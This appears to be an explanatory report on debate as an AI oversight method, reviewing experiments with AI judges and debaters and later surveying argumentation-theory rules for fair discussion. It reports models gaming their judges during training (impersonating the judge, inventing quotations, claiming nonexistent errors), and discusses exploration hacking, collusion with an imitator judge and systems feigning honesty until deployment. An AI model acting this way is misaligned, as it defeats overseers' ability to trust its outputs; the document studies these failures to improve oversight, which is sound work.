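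In a mixed protocol, one person read the debate and then discussed it in a chat with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers had instructed each model to defend one of the two statements, so the person got a second, shorter debate instead of two independent opinions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people judge better alongside models that can choose which statement to support.

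An operator could also treat unsure verdicts as undecided. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, but 75.0% were right when the person's confidence was at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, and the rest were right about 56% of the time. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy there. Debaters trained to win might also learn to make judges confident.

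### Errors that most people share

An operator can correct for random mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority view, but this doesn't work for systematic errors, which most people make in the same direction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a debater presents its case can shift people's verdicts towards its side even when the evidence stays the same.

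Irving's 2025 proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is meant to make a debate safe despite some errors of this kind. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a test that sorts questions into those he accepts and those he rejects. He may reject at most a share ε of all questions.
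3. If the debate puts a rejected question to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

Alice has to expect Bob to change the answers that matter most to her case. If she can win anyway, her argument would hold up despite people's real errors, because Bob could have chosen exactly those. Irving concludes that with unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up when a share ε of the answers are wrong. He is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

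Much depends on what "all questions" means. Suppose ε is 1% and it covers every question people are normally asked. Questions about the load on one warehouse roof make up far less than 1% of those questions, so Bob could reject all of them, and Alice could never show that the roof is safe. A reader made a similar objection using questions about whether a computer program ever stops.

The term could instead cover only the questions that trained debaters ask people. Bob could then change only 1% of those questions, but people would have to answer 99% of them correctly. Irving warns that debaters may concentrate on strange questions, most of which could fall within the 1% of ordinary questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that the debate is safe.

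Bob's test may also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking it about each question separately. Cliff returns to its saved state every time, as in cross-examination, so it can't adapt its choices to the debate. The operator checks a random sample of questions to make sure Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to predict which answers Bob will want to change, and that could be very hard.

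Nobody knows how to set ε with confidence either, because many of the questions have no trusted answers to check people's answers against. One option is to compare ordinary judges with expert teams that have more time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which bases the limit on usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

### What rules can't repair in a judge

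Bob's allowance doesn't help if people are wrong about most questions of a certain kind. For example, people may be too optimistic about new safety schemes, and debates about whether such a scheme works could then keep reaching questions that people judge too optimistically. A larger panel would make the same error, and an allowance large enough to cover it would leave Alice unable to win.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In the October 2026 experiments, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. For panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so the choice of models may not explain the gain.

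Instructions also can't make a judge pay attention. Barnes and Christiano found that some of the judges they hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they began screening for people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might have solved the puzzle without the debate.

Finding a judge that reasons well and lacks only the relevant knowledge is harder when the judge is a model. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so people judging far more capable systems may fail in different ways than their judge did. They also expect debaters to learn to exploit current judges unless the rules restrict them. A later section covers such restrictions. If the honest debater narrows the dispute to one false sentence and the judge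 still believes it, the dishonest debater wins, and training rewards it for choosing that sentence.

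## Testing whether the rules work

When a judge believes a false sentence even after the debate has narrowed to it, the rules, the judge or the debaters may be at fault. A designer can find out which by running debates on questions with known answers and changing one thing at a time. A full test has six steps.

1. Choose questions with known answers that the judge can't reliably answer alone.
2. Measure how often the judge is right without help, and how often after hearing a single consultant.
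3. Run debates on the same questions under the full rules.
4. Remove one rule, keep everything else the same, and run the debates again.
5. Under each set of rules, let a dishonest debater search for a way to win, ideally by training it on the judge's verdicts.
6. Record how often the judge is right, and how often the honest debater wins against each dishonest strategy.

If the judge has to choose between one honest and one dishonest debater, the judge's accuracy and the honest debater's win rate are the same number. The two measures can differ in propose-critique-decide, where the proposer and the critic may both be honest.

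An average win rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of debates against invented quotations, 85% against changes of subject, and 40% against a bold claim saved for the last turn. The average is about 72%, but training would push the dishonest debater towards that third tactic, so the designer should judge the rules by the 40% win rate.

The test also needs enough questions. In one comparison, Elasky and colleagues measured a 14-point gain from debate on 976 programming problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5 to 17.8 points. They measured the same gain on 120 visual puzzles, but with a wider interval of 6.1 to 22.7 points. A designer who expects a rule to add about five points probably needs closer to a thousand questions than a hundred.

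### Checking the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key can make debate look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues had this problem with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. In their early experiments, judges approved 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, but only 30% after seeing the solution alone. The team traced the difference to faulty tasks.

One task asked for a series covering a range of dates and said to include both the start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Both debaters' programs produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine. A critic could also win by truthfully predicting that a sound program would fail a broken test. AI models reviewed the whole set for the team and found at least one problem in 646 tasks, or 57%.

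Scoring debates against an answer key may reward bad arguments even when the key is correct. In a pilot debate about a mathematics problem, the critic accepted the most important step without checking it, and the final number happened to be right. A test based only on the final number would count that debate as a success.

### Choosing a comparison

A judge who answers alone is an easy baseline to beat if the debaters have information the judge lacks. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, because the judge then hears only the wrong side in those cases. A harder baseline gives the judge two separately written explanations, which did better than debate in the tests of Disagreement Resolution. Another lets the consultant choose which answer to defend.

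Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. This judge would therefore be right just as often, but would give the system no reason to be honest.

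They propose to measure the agent score difference (ASD) instead, which is how much better a system does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

> ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. If the judge gives 80% to a truthful consultant's answer and 60% to a lying consultant's answer, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

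That judge gives the true answer an average probability of 60% if consultants lie half the time, and 78% if they lie one time in twenty. The ASD is 0.29 in both cases, because the judge rewards honesty by the same amount. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is telling the truth, so the ASD and the judge's accuracy carry the same information.

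Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the debating systems had a calculator, but the judge did not. The reported scores use squared errors instead of logarithms, so they can range from −2 to 2.

| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
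| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, which suggests that letting the judge ask questions gave a lying consultant more chances to mislead it. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small and, with 100 questions, uncertain. Results did not differ significantly among the four versions of debate, which had two or four turns, taken simultaneously or sequentially.

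The ASD also has weaknesses. The experimenters have to tell a model to lie, and it may lie less skilfully than a model that has learned to. The published figures are also averages over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, because one piece of insecure code that passes review could do great harm.

### Experiments in 2023 and 2024

In the first experiments, people debated for one or two turns about a text that the judge had not read, and the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, however, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that judges who could not see the text were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, and needed less information to reach a verdict. When more skilled humans replaced the AI debaters, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. According to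 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and stories from QuALITY. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words, and software marked the quotations that matched the story.

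| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Consultants could also use verified quotations, so the quotation rule doesn't explain why debate did better than consultancy. A consultant who could quote raised the AI judge's accuracy by only six points. But half the consultants quoted in support of the wrong answer, so that gain doesn't show how much verified quotation helps within a debate.

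Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent. However, choosing among drafts is a much weaker search for dishonest strategies than training.

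In both studies, the judge lacked the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also covers tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model. Across nine tasks with 128 questions each, debate always beat consultancy in which the consultant was assigned an answer. Debate was clearly better than the judge working alone when the judge lacked a text, but it helped only a little or not at all when nothing was hidden.

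Adding turns, showing the judge worked examples and asking it to reason step by step all made little difference. An opponent did make a difference when a system chose its own answer. Without an opponent, the system (called a consultant) convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. With an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

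### A critic for a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a study of when debate helps a judge that lacks ability rather than information. One model proposed a solution, and a copy of it decided whether to agree or disagree. Both then spoke twice, simultaneously, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were programming problems from CodeContests+ and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge always saw the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

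The team scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge who approves every solution can still have high accuracy. If 73.7% of solutions are correct, that judge is 73.7% accurate. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for incorrect solutions, which is zero for a judge who never rejects anything. The judge who approves everything therefore gets a macro-F1 of only about 42%.

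| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks the work: consultancy | Judge checks the work: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
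| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges checked what the critic said in the three successful pairings, but in the other two they tended to summarise the critic's view without testing it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what the critic says, but they treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

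Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it.

The team then changed one part of the format at a time. Removing every speech after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from giving the judge more text.

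The judge's instructions had a larger effect. They originally told the judge to trace through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a concrete input that would make the program fail before rejecting it, and lean towards approval when in doubt. When the team removed all of this for the first pairing in the table, the consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 77.4%, but the debate score only from 83.3% to 84.7%. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell by about half, to 7.3 points. With these simpler instructions and a judge as capable as the debaters, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. For gpt-oss, the simpler instructions lowered every score, partly because its judge began producing verdicts the software could not read.

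These debaters argued for what they thought was right, and nobody trained or told them to deceive the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. This shows that a weak judge can learn from a good critic, but it doesn't show that the rules would protect the judge from a dishonest critic.

### Judge exploitation in training

Judge exploitation means winning a debate by appealing to the judge's predictable errors instead of to the merits. Training encourages it by rewarding any phrase that sways the judge, which makes that phrase more common. Kenton and colleagues measured it in their August 2026 study, the mathematics experiment cited in earlier sections.

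They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution. The comparison condition had the same judge but no critic. They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

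Without a critic, the proposer's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to add remarks in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer stopped using these tricks. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference is small, but debate's accuracy also lasted, which matters because an operator without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

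Part of the difference may come from the training setup. To keep training with two players stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer to write solutions. Slower learning could have delayed judge exploitation even if the critic had done nothing. Training without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much the critic contributed.

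#### Constraints on the players

The critic needed constraints too. Without a word limit, it soon won on almost every problem, though Kenton and colleagues give no figures for those preliminary runs. They conclude that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. Their main restriction was the word limit on critiques. They pooled the results for the three limits they tried, so the 74.7% figure doesn't show which limit worked best.

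Other rule changes did not help. When the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, with no critic, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the restriction. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to exploit the judge sooner. Allowing draws in debates, or using a critic that did not train alongside the proposer, worked no better than having no critic.

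#### An extra round

Kenton and colleagues found that giving the proposer a final reply helped only when they weakened the judge. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with both a critique and a reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. Even with the reply, its verdicts started out less reliable than the ordinary judge's, and their reliability then declined at about the same rate.

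This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches add nothing. One explanation is that their critics were not trained to win, so there was little deception to answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic had learned to invent quotations, and the proposer needed a turn to deny them. A rule may therefore look useless in tests with untrained debaters but be necessary once training has produced the behaviour it guards against.

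#### Dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer soon learned to ignore its instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its accuracy ended up about as high as usual. With the weakened judge, the dishonest critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist throughout training, and the judge kept accepting these claims, so the reward did not correct the critic's dishonesty.

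In another experiment, the team rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The task also made persuasion harder than debate theory assumes. The judge had to assess the final answer rather than the reasoning, so a flaw in one step did not prove the answer wrong, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

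Finally, tricks that work on a judge carry over easily to new problems. When the team trained the proposer on a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well than before, but its ability to convince the judge carried over almost as well. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

The MATS experiment with the back-stabbing critic had a similar design, but its judge got worse during training. The experiment used smaller models, easier problems and a cap on the model's reasoning. Whether debate training protects or corrupts a judge therefore seems to depend on details like these as well as on the format.

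### Which results isolate a rule

Most published comparisons are between whole formats, such as debate and consultancy. Debate adds an opponent, but the two formats often also differ in how much each side may write and whether the judge can ask questions, so a better result for debate doesn't show which of its rules helped. A few experiments avoid this problem by changing only one feature of the format.

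| What changed | Source | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches after the critic's opening removed | Elasky and colleagues | No measurable change | Later speeches, with untrained debaters |
| Judge's instructions simplified | Elasky and colleagues | Gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points in one pairing | The judge's instructions |
| Proposer's final reply added | Kenton and colleagues | Better verdicts with a weakened judge, no change with the ordinary one | One turn, with trained debaters |
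| Limit on the critic's length removed | Kenton and colleagues | Critic won on almost every problem | The length limit, but without published figures |
| Simultaneous turns or sequential ones | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | No significant difference | Speaking order, on easy problems |
| Consultancy replaced by debate | Khan and colleagues | 54% to 76% with an AI judge | Nothing smaller than the format |
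| Critic added in training | Kenton and colleagues | 72.6% to 74.7% | Nothing smaller than the format, and the learning rate also differed |

None of these experiments used recursion, cross-examination or a limit on sensitivity. Those rules have the most theory behind them, but the evidence for them comes mainly from proofs and from the OpenAI team's experience with human debaters. A designer could test recursion by running the same debates with and without the requirement to narrow the dispute, keeping the total number of words fixed. The test would need questions whose arguments are too long for the judge to follow all at once, so school mathematics problems wouldn't be suitable.

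All the judges in the table were AI models, except for some in Khan and colleagues' study. The results may not carry over to people, who gained more from debate than most models did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### What good rules leave unproven

Even rules that pass every test don't guarantee that a trained system will be honest. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch lists what else an operator would have to show. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. In each 12-hour run, the agent does one or two weeks of human work and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

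The operator would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has produced debaters that play close to the best possible strategy.
2. Debaters that play this well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small once the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The debate protocol mainly supports the second claim, and only if the judge's verdicts are good enough.

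#### Exploration in training

Self-play can improve only the strategies that debaters try. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument to keep training from reinforcing it, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. For example, a critic that wanted a certain kind of sabotage to go unnoticed could avoid mentioning it. Its results would level off, and training would look complete.

UK AISI doesn't know how to rule this out, but it suggests several checks. One is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the critic finds no new way to lower the proposer's reward, the proposer was probably already playing well. But a critic that is also holding back would produce the same result. Another check is to have a trusted model generate many arguments and keep the best, which the trained debater should be able to beat.

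#### Human input

Systematic errors by judges don't cancel out during training, so the debaters learn to exploit them. An operator can look for such errors by holding trial debates on questions with known answers. This works in mathematics, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, and judges may make different mistakes on those.

Most verdicts in training would come from a model that imitates people, so the operator also has to show that the imitation is accurate. UK AISI's main worry is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Since the imitator doesn't need to be very capable, UK AISI proposes testing whether it is able to deceive in this way.

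#### Behaviour after deployment

A system that debates honestly in training may act differently once people rely on it, because its tasks have changed or it was only pretending to be honest. UK AISI proposes to keep training the system during use. Debates would continue to assess its actions, and it would learn from the results at regular intervals. A version of the model trained to check papers would also debate each finished paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time.

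This limits how often the system errs but doesn't prevent all errors, so the last claim depends on how much harm a few errors can do. UK AISI assumes that each error is as harmful as it could be. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them, about ten, are bad. If sabotaging the research would take 50 bad actions, the system is probably safe to use, but if one false result would be enough, it isn't. The calculation fails if the agent can coordinate with later copies of itself despite the resets, or if it can do damage with true but misleading statements, which a debate about whether the paper contains false claims could miss.

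If a single action could cause a disaster, retraining the system afterwards would be too late, so the operator would need evidence beforehand that the system isn't behaving well only during training. UK AISI has only early ideas about how to get this evidence.

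## The rules argumentation theory sets for a fair discussion

ICAR's *Rules*, a reference page from a French linguistics laboratory, lists seven rules for fair argument that Levi Hedge published in a logic textbook in 1838. Hedge wanted each side to define the disputed question clearly, to regard the other as equally able and keen on the truth, and never to accuse it of hidden motives. Such rules suit people who already care more about the truth than about winning. Argumentation theory, the academic study of how people argue and how they should, has since produced rules that apply to what participants say, whatever their motives.

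One set of rules comes from pragma-dialectics, an approach that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in the 1970s. It starts from an ideal called a critical discussion, in which two parties find out whether a claim that one of them defends, called a standpoint, can withstand the other's doubts.

### The four stages

A critical discussion has four stages, as van Eemeren (2018) explains in *Argumentation Theory*.

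1. **Confrontation.** One party states a standpoint, and the other doubts or rejects it.
2. **Opening.** The parties agree on starting points and procedure. One becomes the protagonist, who defends the standpoint, and the other the antagonist, who criticises it.
3. **Argumentation.** The protagonist gives arguments, the antagonist responds to them, and the protagonist adds more where they are needed.
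4. **Conclusion.** Either the protagonist withdraws the standpoint or the antagonist accepts it.

In the dispute over the warehouse roof, the debaters skipped the opening stage. One of them cited a load rating before they had agreed which roof the panels would go on, and they then argued about what "old roof" meant. Real discussions often leave a stage unspoken or take the stages out of order, but van Eemeren considers all four necessary for a reasonable result. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the stages to criticise ChatGPT's advice to a child who wanted to talk their parents into buying a new phone. ChatGPT suggested arguments without first asking why the child wanted one.

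### The ten rules

In 2004, van Eemeren and Grootendorst published ten rules, or "commandments", for such discussions. A fallacy is any move that breaks one of these rules, because such moves prevent or hinder the parties from resolving their disagreement on the merits (van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie, 2021). The table states each rule briefly, with a violation from the warehouse dispute.

| Rule | What it requires | A violation |
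|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let the other party state standpoints and question them | "You aren't an engineer, so keep out of this." |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint when asked | "Prove that the roof can't carry the panels." |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only what the other party has actually claimed | "My opponent is against solar power." |
| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it | "The panels would pay for themselves within six years." |
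| 5. Unexpressed premise | Don't invent the other party's unstated assumptions or disown your own | Citing the new wing's rating, then denying any assumption that the panels would go there |
| 6. Starting point | Don't falsely claim or deny that something is agreed | "We all accept that the panels are light." |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning presented as logically conclusive must be valid | "Strong roofs pass inspection. This one passed, so it must be strong." |
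| 8. Argument scheme | Use other kinds of argument only where they fit, and correctly | "My accountant says the roof is strong enough." |
| 9. Concluding | Give up a standpoint after a failed defence, and give up doubts after a successful one | "I can't answer your objection, but I'm still right." |
| 10. Language use | Don't be unclear or ambiguous, or misread the other party on purpose | Using "the roof" for the old roof in one turn and the new wing in the next |

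Only one of the ten rules concerns logical validity. Errors that share a traditional name can also break different rules, as do three that textbooks have called fallacious appeals to authority. Someone who says "Take my word for it" refuses to defend the standpoint, which breaks rule 2. A builder whose only argument is his thirty years of honest work breaks rule 4. Someone who cites an accountant as an authority on whether a roof is strong enough breaks rule 8.

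#### Relevance

Rule 4 excludes appeals to emotion or to the speaker's good character when they take the place of reasons. It also excludes good arguments for a different standpoint. In a dispute about whether a roof can carry solar panels, for example, the payback period is irrelevant because it supports a different claim, that the panels are a sound investment. It would be relevant if the parties were deciding whether to buy the panels. Applying the rule requires knowing exactly what the standpoint is and having some understanding of the subject, to see whether an argument supports it.

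#### Burden of proof

Under rule 2, whoever puts forward a standpoint has the burden of proof. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, give an example from a 1981 Dutch newspaper. A Mr Geertsma alleged that something must have cost a fortune and that the money had to come from somewhere. He then said that he couldn't prove this and that it wasn't his responsibility to find out, although under the rule it was.

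A party who only doubts a standpoint has nothing to prove. If the antagonist asks why anyone should think the roof is strong enough, the protagonist has to answer, but an antagonist who says the roof would collapse has put forward a second standpoint and has to defend it. Objections to an argument work the same way. "Why should I accept step 12?" expresses a doubt, but "there is a mistake somewhere in your argument" is a claim, and an opponent may ask for the reasons behind it. This is a problem for an honest debater who is sure that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake but can't say where it is.

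A protagonist can also evade the burden of proof by making the standpoint impossible to criticise. For example, if the installer says that the roof can carry any properly fitted panels, and would treat a collapse as proof that someone had fitted them badly, no evidence could count against the claim.

#### Starting points

The parties need some common ground, because an argument can't persuade anyone who rejects all its premises. To protect this common ground, Rule 6 bars a party from presenting a disputed premise as agreed or self-evident, and from later denying a premise it accepted. Disputed premises are easy to miss in questions. For example, "How much will we save once the panels are on the new wing?" presupposes that the panels will go there.

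The starting points that the parties must agree on can be false, because a critical discussion tests a standpoint against what the antagonist has accepted. An antagonist who mistakenly accepts the 150-kilogram rating for the old roof may therefore have to accept the conclusion, even though both parties followed the rules.

#### Closure

Rule 9 limits what the parties can conclude when a discussion ends. A protagonist who can't show that the roof is strong enough has to withdraw the standpoint, but that doesn't mean the antagonist has shown that the roof is too weak.

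Van Eemeren distinguishes resolving a disagreement from settling it. The parties resolve it when one of them changes position because of the arguments. A vote, a coin toss or a third party's verdict only settles it. The rules give nobody the power to declare a winner, so a participant who breaks rule 9 by refusing to give way can keep a disagreement unresolved forever. Courts avoid this with judges and time limits for appeals, although a time limit restricts the freedom that rule 1 protects. In *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, van Eemeren allows for such differences to some extent, because the criteria for following a rule can vary with the setting.

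#### Whether people accept the rules

Rules that participants find unreasonable would be hard to use. In a research project that ran from 1996 to 2008, van Eemeren and his colleagues asked people to rate short dialogues on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The dialogues covered 24 types of fallacy, along with sound arguments that looked similar. On average, people rated every type of fallacy below the midpoint except dismissing criticism because the critic has the same fault. They generally rated the sound arguments as reasonable. But the tests covered violations of only four rules (1, 2, 8 and 9), and the researchers chose clear examples on neutral subjects. People may be worse at recognizing a fallacy when a skilled speaker disguises it.

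### Commitment stores

Rule 6 requires a record of what each party has accepted. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 and 1971 publications probably began the modern study of formal dialogue systems, gave each participant a commitment store, a public list of the statements they must stand by. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sets out the usual rules for updating it, which are simple.

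| Move | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|
| Claim something | Adds the claim |
| Ask "why?" | None |
| Give an argument | Adds its premises and its conclusion |
| Concede something | Adds what the speaker conceded |
| Retract something | Removes it |

In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe, and Olga asks why. He says that it has an airbag, so his store now contains both statements. Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, so that statement goes into her store too. But she argues that the car isn't safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. If she later denied that the car had an airbag, Paul could point to her concession.

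A person can be committed to a claim without believing it. A suspect who pleads innocent is committed to being innocent, even if he knows he is guilty. This makes the commitment store practical, because anyone can check what a person has said without knowing what they think.

A designer can use the stores to forbid moves. Two common rules stop participants from contradicting their own commitments and from demanding reasons for something they have already accepted. A system that Jim Mackenzie published in 1979 instead lets one participant point out a contradiction and demand that the other withdraw part of it. Rules on retraction are harder to set. If participants may take back anything at any time, they can drop a claim whenever they have trouble defending it and try something else, and the discussion makes no progress. In Prakken's system, a participant can retract a statement only in reply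 to a challenge.

Commitment stores don't keep a discussion on topic. Prakken shows that Mackenzie's rules allow one person to make a claim, the other to make an unrelated claim, the first to ask about a third matter, and so on.

### Types of dialogue

Whether a move is proper also depends on what the participants are trying to do. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) summarises the six types of dialogue that Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished in 1995.

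| Type | What the participants want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One wants an answer that the other presumably knows | The owner asks an engineer for the load rating |
| Inquiry | Together, they want an answer that nobody knows yet | Engineers investigate why the roof sags |
| Persuasion | One wants the other to accept a claim | The installer argues that the roof is strong enough |
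| Negotiation | They want to agree on how to divide something | The owner and the installer bargain over the price |
| Deliberation | Together, they want to decide what to do | The owner and the tenants choose between panels and insulation |
| Eristic | Each wants to defeat the other | Two rivals quarrel in front of a crowd |

A move can be proper in one type of dialogue and a fallacy in another. In a negotiation, the owner may threaten to hire another installer unless the price comes down. But if an installer in a persuasion dialogue threatens to cancel the contract unless the owner agrees that the roof is strong, the threat gives the owner no reason to believe that it is. An owner who is only seeking information can reasonably take the engineer's word for the load rating, but an engineer trying to persuade a doubtful owner has to explain it.

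The types also differ in how much information participants should volunteer. In an inquiry, an engineer who finds evidence against her own theory should report it, because everyone is trying to find the same answer. In a persuasion dialogue, she may leave it for the other side to find.

Participants can move from one type of dialogue to another without noticing. Suppose the installer is losing the argument about the roof and offers a 10% discount. If the owner accepts, they have completed a negotiation, but the installer still hasn't shown that the roof can carry the panels.

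### Prakken's relevance rule

Prakken's own system covers persuasion dialogues between a proponent, who makes the opening claim, and an opponent. Every move after the first must attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other player. Attacks include counterarguments and the question "why?". Surrenders are concessions and retractions. Players can reply to any of each other's earlier moves, not just the latest, so the moves form a tree.

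Each attacking move, including the opening claim, is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, and otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in, and one can work out the status of the other moves by going from the ends of the branches back to the opening claim. The proponent is winning whenever the opening claim is in.

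A reply is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening claim, except that a surrender is relevant if an attack at the same place would have changed that status. The example below applies this rule to the warehouse dispute, where P is the proponent and O the opponent.

| Move | What the player says | Replies to | Opening claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The roof can carry the panels | – | In |
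| O2 | Why? | P1 | Out |
| P3 | Its rating is 150 kilograms per square metre | O2 | In |
| O4 | That is the new wing, and the panels would go on the old roof | P3 | Out |
| P5 | The old roof held a greater weight of snow last winter | O2 | In |

With P5, the proponent has stopped defending the load rating and given a new answer to "why?". The opponent must now reply and is considering two attacks.

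- **Barred:** "The 150-kilogram rating is twenty years old." This attacks P3, which is already out because of O4. The question "why?" still has a good answer in P5, so the opening claim stays in.
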